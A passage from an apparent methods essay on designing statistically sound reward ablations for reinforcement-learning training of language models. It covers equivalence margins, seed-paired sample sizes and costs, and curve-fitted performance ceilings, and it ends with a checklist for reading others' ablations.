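*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) applies this method to techniques that make models cheaper to run. Outputs are rated on a seven-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.3 points fixed before the run. In one comparison, a Llama arm that should have matched the unmodified model scored 0.14 points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The difference is statistically significant, but the two still count as equivalent because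 the whole interval lies inside the margin.

The required number of runs follows from the two tests. Both pass when d is closer to zero than δ − 1.645 × SE. If the true difference is zero, d falls within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time, so an 80% chance of passing requires δ = (1.645 + 1.282) × SE. For independent arms with n runs each and a standard deviation of σ between seeds, SE is σ√(2/n), which gives

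n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × σ² / δ²

When the arms share seeds, the variance of the seed-by-seed differences replaces 2σ²:

number of pairs = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (standard deviation of the differences)² / δ²

Unlike the earlier formula for detecting a difference, these formulas plan for a true difference of zero.

### A worked design and its cost

The numbers here are arithmetic based on a pilot, not results from a completed test. In the first 180 steps of the experiment by Jayadas and colleagues, the floored arm's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds. The floored arm differed from the plain F1 arm by 0.9, 0.9 and −1.0 points, and those differences have a standard deviation of 1.1. With a margin of 1 point:

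- Independent arms: 2 × 8.57 × 1.5² / 1² = 38.6, so 39 runs per arm
- Arms paired by seed: 8.57 × 1.1² / 1² = 10.4, so 11 pairs

Jayadas and colleagues, who had a compute grant, put the cost of a full run at roughly $120 to $140 of rented compute. At $130 a run, the independent design costs about $10,100 and the paired design about $2,900. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the cost:

| Margin | Runs per arm, independent | Cost | Pairs | Cost |
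|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 | $2,600 | 3 | $800 |
| 1 point | 39 | $10,100 | 11 | $2,900 |
| 0.5 points | 155 | $40,300 | 42 | $10,900 |

The formulas treat the standard deviation as known. Using a t-test to account for its uncertainty raises the required number of pairs from 11 to about 12, and from 3 to about 5. The number also depends on the true effect. If the floor really adds half a point, we need about 30 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that it adds less than one point.

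One of the two tests is often enough for a length reward. If the goal is shorter answers, researchers need to rule out an unacceptable loss of accuracy but not a gain. With the same noise and a one-point limit on the loss, this takes about 8 pairs.

The saving from pairing is uncertain because it assumes a correlation of about 0.7 between the arms' scores, which three seeds can't establish. If the true correlation is zero, the paired design needs 39 pairs. In the same experiment, the differences between F1 and exact match had a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and at that spread a one-point margin would require 83 pairs. Researchers should still use the same seeds in both arms, since doing so takes no extra compute.

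The pilot's standard deviations are very uncertain. With only three differences, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of 1.1 points runs from about 0.6 to 6.9, so the required number of pairs could be from 3 to about 400. A cautious planner could use the upper end of a one-sided 80% interval instead of the estimate. That gives 47 pairs with a three-seed pilot, but only 18 if a ten-seed pilot finds the same spread. The seven extra pilot pairs would cost about $1,800 and save about $7,500 on the main experiment.

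Researchers can also start with 11 pairs, re-estimate the spread partway through without looking at which arm is ahead, and then extend the experiment to a new fixed size. Adding pairs one at a time until the interval fits inside the margin would make false claims of equivalence more likely.

The cost also depends on how long each run trains. The $130 per run covers a full epoch of about 312 steps, while the standard deviation of 1.1 points comes from the first 180. Stopping every run at step 180 would lower the cost of 11 pairs to about $1,700, but the result would apply only to that amount of training. Over the full runs, the differences had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which would mean 102 pairs and about $26,500. The runs' unequal lengths probably inflated that standard deviation.

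### Fixing the plan before the main runs

A dated public file can hold the plan. Kaplan wrote predictions for every arm into the analysis script before generating any output, then released the script. For a reward ablation, the file should list seeds not used in the pilot, the decoding settings, and how many tuning trials each arm received.

The test should also have a rule for failed runs. A run that collapses keeps its low score, because the reward may have caused the collapse. If a hardware fault stops a run, researchers can restart it with the same seed, applying the same rule in both arms.

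The pilot scores above come from the best of up to 18 checkpoints, chosen on the test questions. Jayadas and colleagues write that a selection rule independent of the reported score would do most to strengthen their result. A simple rule is to average the scores at steps 160, 170 and 180. The pilot has to use the same rule as the main test, because scores at fixed steps could vary more than best scores, especially if some runs have collapsed by then.

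The primary benchmark must be large because adding seeds doesn't remove data noise. A one-point margin requires a total standard error of at most 0.34 points. On 500 questions with accuracy near 50%, Wang's rule gives a paired standard error of 2.2 points for single runs. Even if data noise is only a sixth of prediction noise, as in Wang's SWE-bench Verified example, data noise alone contributes nearly 0.4 points. Five hundred questions would then be too few for a one-point claim about questions in general, however many seeds the researchers train.

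The search agents' 51,713 questions are enough if every question is weighted equally, but not if every benchmark is weighted equally, because Bamboogle then contributes most of the data noise.

An average can also hide effects that vary in size or direction across problems. In Kaplan's study, one method of storing weights in 3 bits lowered ratings by 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems and 1.1 points on multi-step maths. If the reward might help only on hard problems, the plan should make performance on those problems the primary measure or set a separate margin for them.

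### The three verdicts

If the whole 90% interval lies beyond the margin on one side, the reward matters, whether it helps or harms. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the reward does not matter by that standard. If the interval crosses either edge of the margin, the result is undecided. The examples below use a one-point margin and a standard deviation of 1.1 for the differences.

| Mean difference | Pairs | 90% interval | Verdict |
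|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 11 | 1.3 to 2.5 | Matters |
| 0.2 | 11 | −0.4 to 0.8 | Does not matter within 1 point |
| 0.8 | 11 | 0.2 to 1.4 | Undecided |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Does not matter within 1 point |
| 0.3 (the pilot) | 3 | −1.6 to 2.1 | Undecided |

The 0.8-point gain would be significant in an ordinary t-test, and many papers would report it as a success. The gain is probably real, but it could be too small to justify the reward. With 40 pairs, the 0.5-point gain is also real, and in this case there is enough data to conclude that it is below the threshold the researchers chose.

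The verdict will often be "undecided". If the true effect is exactly one point, this happens about 90% of the time. With 11 pairs, the true effect must be nearly two points for an 80% chance of concluding that the reward matters. An undecided result is still useful if it is reported with its interval and seed-level scores, because another team can add new seeds to it.

A verdict that the reward matters still doesn't explain why. An arm with shuffled auxiliary scores can help with that, as described earlier.

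### How other proposed standards compare

Several published proposals cover parts of this protocol. Unlike the others, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) fits a curve to the whole of training instead of comparing scores at one step.

| Proposal | What it repeats | Training noise | Support for "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | At least ten evaluation runs | Not covered | None |
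| Wang | Answers to the same questions, paired and averaged | Not covered by the question-level test | An interval, but no margin |
| Kaplan | Prompts, with null tests and positive controls | Not covered, since nothing is retrained | A margin fixed in advance |
| Khatri and colleagues | Evaluations along the training curve | Three runs of one recipe | An error margin of about 2 points on the ceiling |

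The ten-run minimum and Wang's paired analysis both make a trained model's score more precise, which lowers the σ in the seed calculation, but neither can replace training with multiple seeds. Wang warns against using the variation between training seeds as the standard for statistical significance, and compares many pairs of models that differ only in their seed. More of those pairs differed significantly than chance would predict on Natural Questions, and fewer than chance would predict on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The warning makes sense for deciding whether two particular models differ, but for a claim about a reward, the Natural Questions result is another reason to treat seeds as the unit of analysis.

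Kaplan's null tests are the most useful addition. One compares two samples from the same unmodified model, so any average difference between them must be noise. Another samples from the model using a faster generation method that should leave its output distribution unchanged, so a difference points to a software fault. During development, the second test caught two defects that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality.

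A reward ablation can copy the second test by running the auxiliary reward's code with a weight of zero. A few such runs could reveal a large fault, such as code that accidentally changes the batch size, but not a one-point bias.

Kaplan also includes positive controls, arms with a known loss that the experiment should detect. The measured losses in both controls were in the right direction and order, but about twice as large as predicted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) extends the idea to fine-tuned models by varying the share of harmful advice in their training data. A comparable control for RLVR would reverse a known share of the correctness labels and check that the score falls. This would show that the benchmark score responds to the reward, but it would require another arm.

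### Separating the ceiling from the speed

Khatri and colleagues model the score R as a function of training compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A reward that changes only C_mid or B makes learning faster or slower, while one that changes A affects the score the model can eventually reach.

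Suppose two rewards start from a score of 40% and both have B = 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 65% but reaches its halfway point at 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Fast reward, lower ceiling | Slow reward, higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 54.8% | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 59.2% | 58.5% |
| 16,000 | 59.7% | 62.2% |

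An ablation stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours would show the fast reward ahead by more than eight points, even though the slow one eventually scores higher. A fixed-horizon test, including the one above, can detect this reversal only if the horizon is long enough.

The fitted ceiling, A, is noisy too. Khatri and colleagues ran their final recipe, ScaleRL, three times independently and found that A varied by at most ±0.015. They adopted ±0.02, or 2 percentage points, as the error margin. The observed variation corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points, though three runs give only a rough estimate. With that standard deviation, two single runs of equally good recipes could have fitted ceilings about 4 points apart, so a 2-point margin seems too lenient for comparing one run with another.

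They conclude that common additions, including length penalties, mainly change efficiency and have little effect on the ceiling. This is relevant to auxiliary rewards, but their recipe interrupts long answers when it doesn't use a length penalty. They therefore compare two ways of limiting length, which doesn't show what a length penalty adds to an outcome-only arm with no length control.

The choice of curve matters when runs are short. Fitting the sigmoid above to the first half of their 100,000 GPU-hour run gave a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the run levelled off, while fitting a power law gave an implausible 1.0. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most compute-limited runs stop long before the plateau, and also fits a formula in which the score keeps rising with the logarithm of compute. Both this formula and the sigmoid explained over 99% of the variance on average.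 Because the logarithmic formula has no ceiling, a close fit is weak evidence for the value of A. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in maths and less so in coding and planning.

Curve fitting seems most useful for choosing a training horizon and describing differences in learning speed. To claim that a reward raises the ceiling, a team should train until performance is close to its plateau, fit a curve to each seed separately, and use the fitted ceilings as the data in the equivalence test.

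### Large models and other recipes

One run in the final ablations of Khatri and colleagues took 16,000 GPU-hours. Eleven pairs of runs at that scale would take 352,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as their whole study, which used more than 400,000. Few teams have enough compute to do this for one reward term, so most will run the full protocol on a small model.

The verdict may not transfer to other models, which is a serious concern. Jayadas and colleagues' pilot on a 0.6-billion-parameter model suggested that the format floor would do worst, but at 0.8 billion parameters it did about as well as plain F1. The base model and training software had also changed, so size may not be the cause. Exact match did worst in their main experiment but beat plain F1 in a separate study of models with at least 3 billion parameters.

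Jayadas and colleagues point out that a third comparison, at 7 billion parameters, favoured F1 again. They suggest that which reward does better depends on whether the F1-trained model stops giving answers, as it did in the study favouring exact match. If so, a team would learn more from checking for that failure at the larger size than from the parameter count. A few large runs can reveal this kind of failure but can't confirm that a one-point effect has stayed the same.

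A reward's effect can also depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues found this kind of dependence for numerical precision. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in their baseline, but made little difference in the complete ScaleRL recipe at 8 billion parameters. On a larger mixture-of-experts model, the same change helped ScaleRL too. Adding a component to a plain recipe can therefore show a different effect from removing it from a full one.

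They would keep components that look redundant, because these can provide stability in other settings. The result on the larger model supports this for numerical precision, but one could use the same argument to justify almost any addition. An auxiliary reward needs its own evidence that it helps in another setting.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much the format floor (the 0.1 minimum for a well-formed wrong answer) counts, so the two could interact. Researchers could run both reward arms with and without the division. If the noise matches the pilot, 11 pairs split between the two recipes would estimate the average effect to within the one-point margin. Showing that the effect is the same in both recipes to within one point would take 21 pairs in each. Comparing two model sizes would also take 21 pairs at each size, which helps explain why evidence on transfer is so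 scarce.

### Whether reliable benchmarking is feasible

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that rigorous performance comparisons in reinforcement learning often require too much computation to be practical. They ran each of eight classic algorithms about 334,000 times on each of fourteen standard environments to approximate true performance closely, then drew smaller samples to see how many seeds a study would need. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds per combination of algorithm and environment, and with some weightings their bootstrap intervals were unreliable below 100 seeds.

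Their task is harder than a typical reward ablation because they ranked many algorithms across very different environments and corrected for all the comparisons, while a reward test can compare two arms on one primary measure. They also found that comparing fewer algorithms can make the best one easier to identify, unless the leaders perform similarly. Eleven pairs can therefore be enough when the differences vary little between seeds and the margin is one point. But their pessimism seems justified for half-point effects on noisy recipes, where a test can quickly require hundreds of runs.

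Their alternative is scientific testing, their term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Of the 144 empirical papers they surveyed from NeurIPS 2022, 91% included performance benchmarks and 35% included such experiments. For expensive systems, they suggest pausing a run, briefly changing one component, measuring the result and returning to the saved state.

Short training branches would work well for testing rewards. A team could take several checkpoints from outcome-only training, continue each one briefly with and without the format floor, and count the groups in which every answer gets the same reward. In the search-agent study, exact match had the smallest gradients at every seed, which is consistent with many groups giving no signal. Short branches could test that explanation with little compute. They couldn't show whether the extra signal improves the final model, so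 a claim about final accuracy would still need complete runs.

### A checklist for reading someone else's ablation

- Is there an outcome-only arm with the same starting model, data, tuning budget and evaluation settings?
- How many training runs does each arm have, and does "seed" mean a training run or an evaluation run?
- Did the researchers fix the horizon, checkpoint rule and primary benchmark before seeing the results?
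- Does the interval include variation between training seeds, and data noise if the claim goes beyond these questions?
- For a claimed gain, is the whole interval above the smallest effect worth having?
- For a claimed null, did the researchers set a margin in advance, and does the 90% interval fit inside it?
- Do the share of unfinished answers and the score from a tolerant grader suggest that the gain is more than formatting or length?
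- Does the claim go beyond the model size, task and recipe that the researchers tested?
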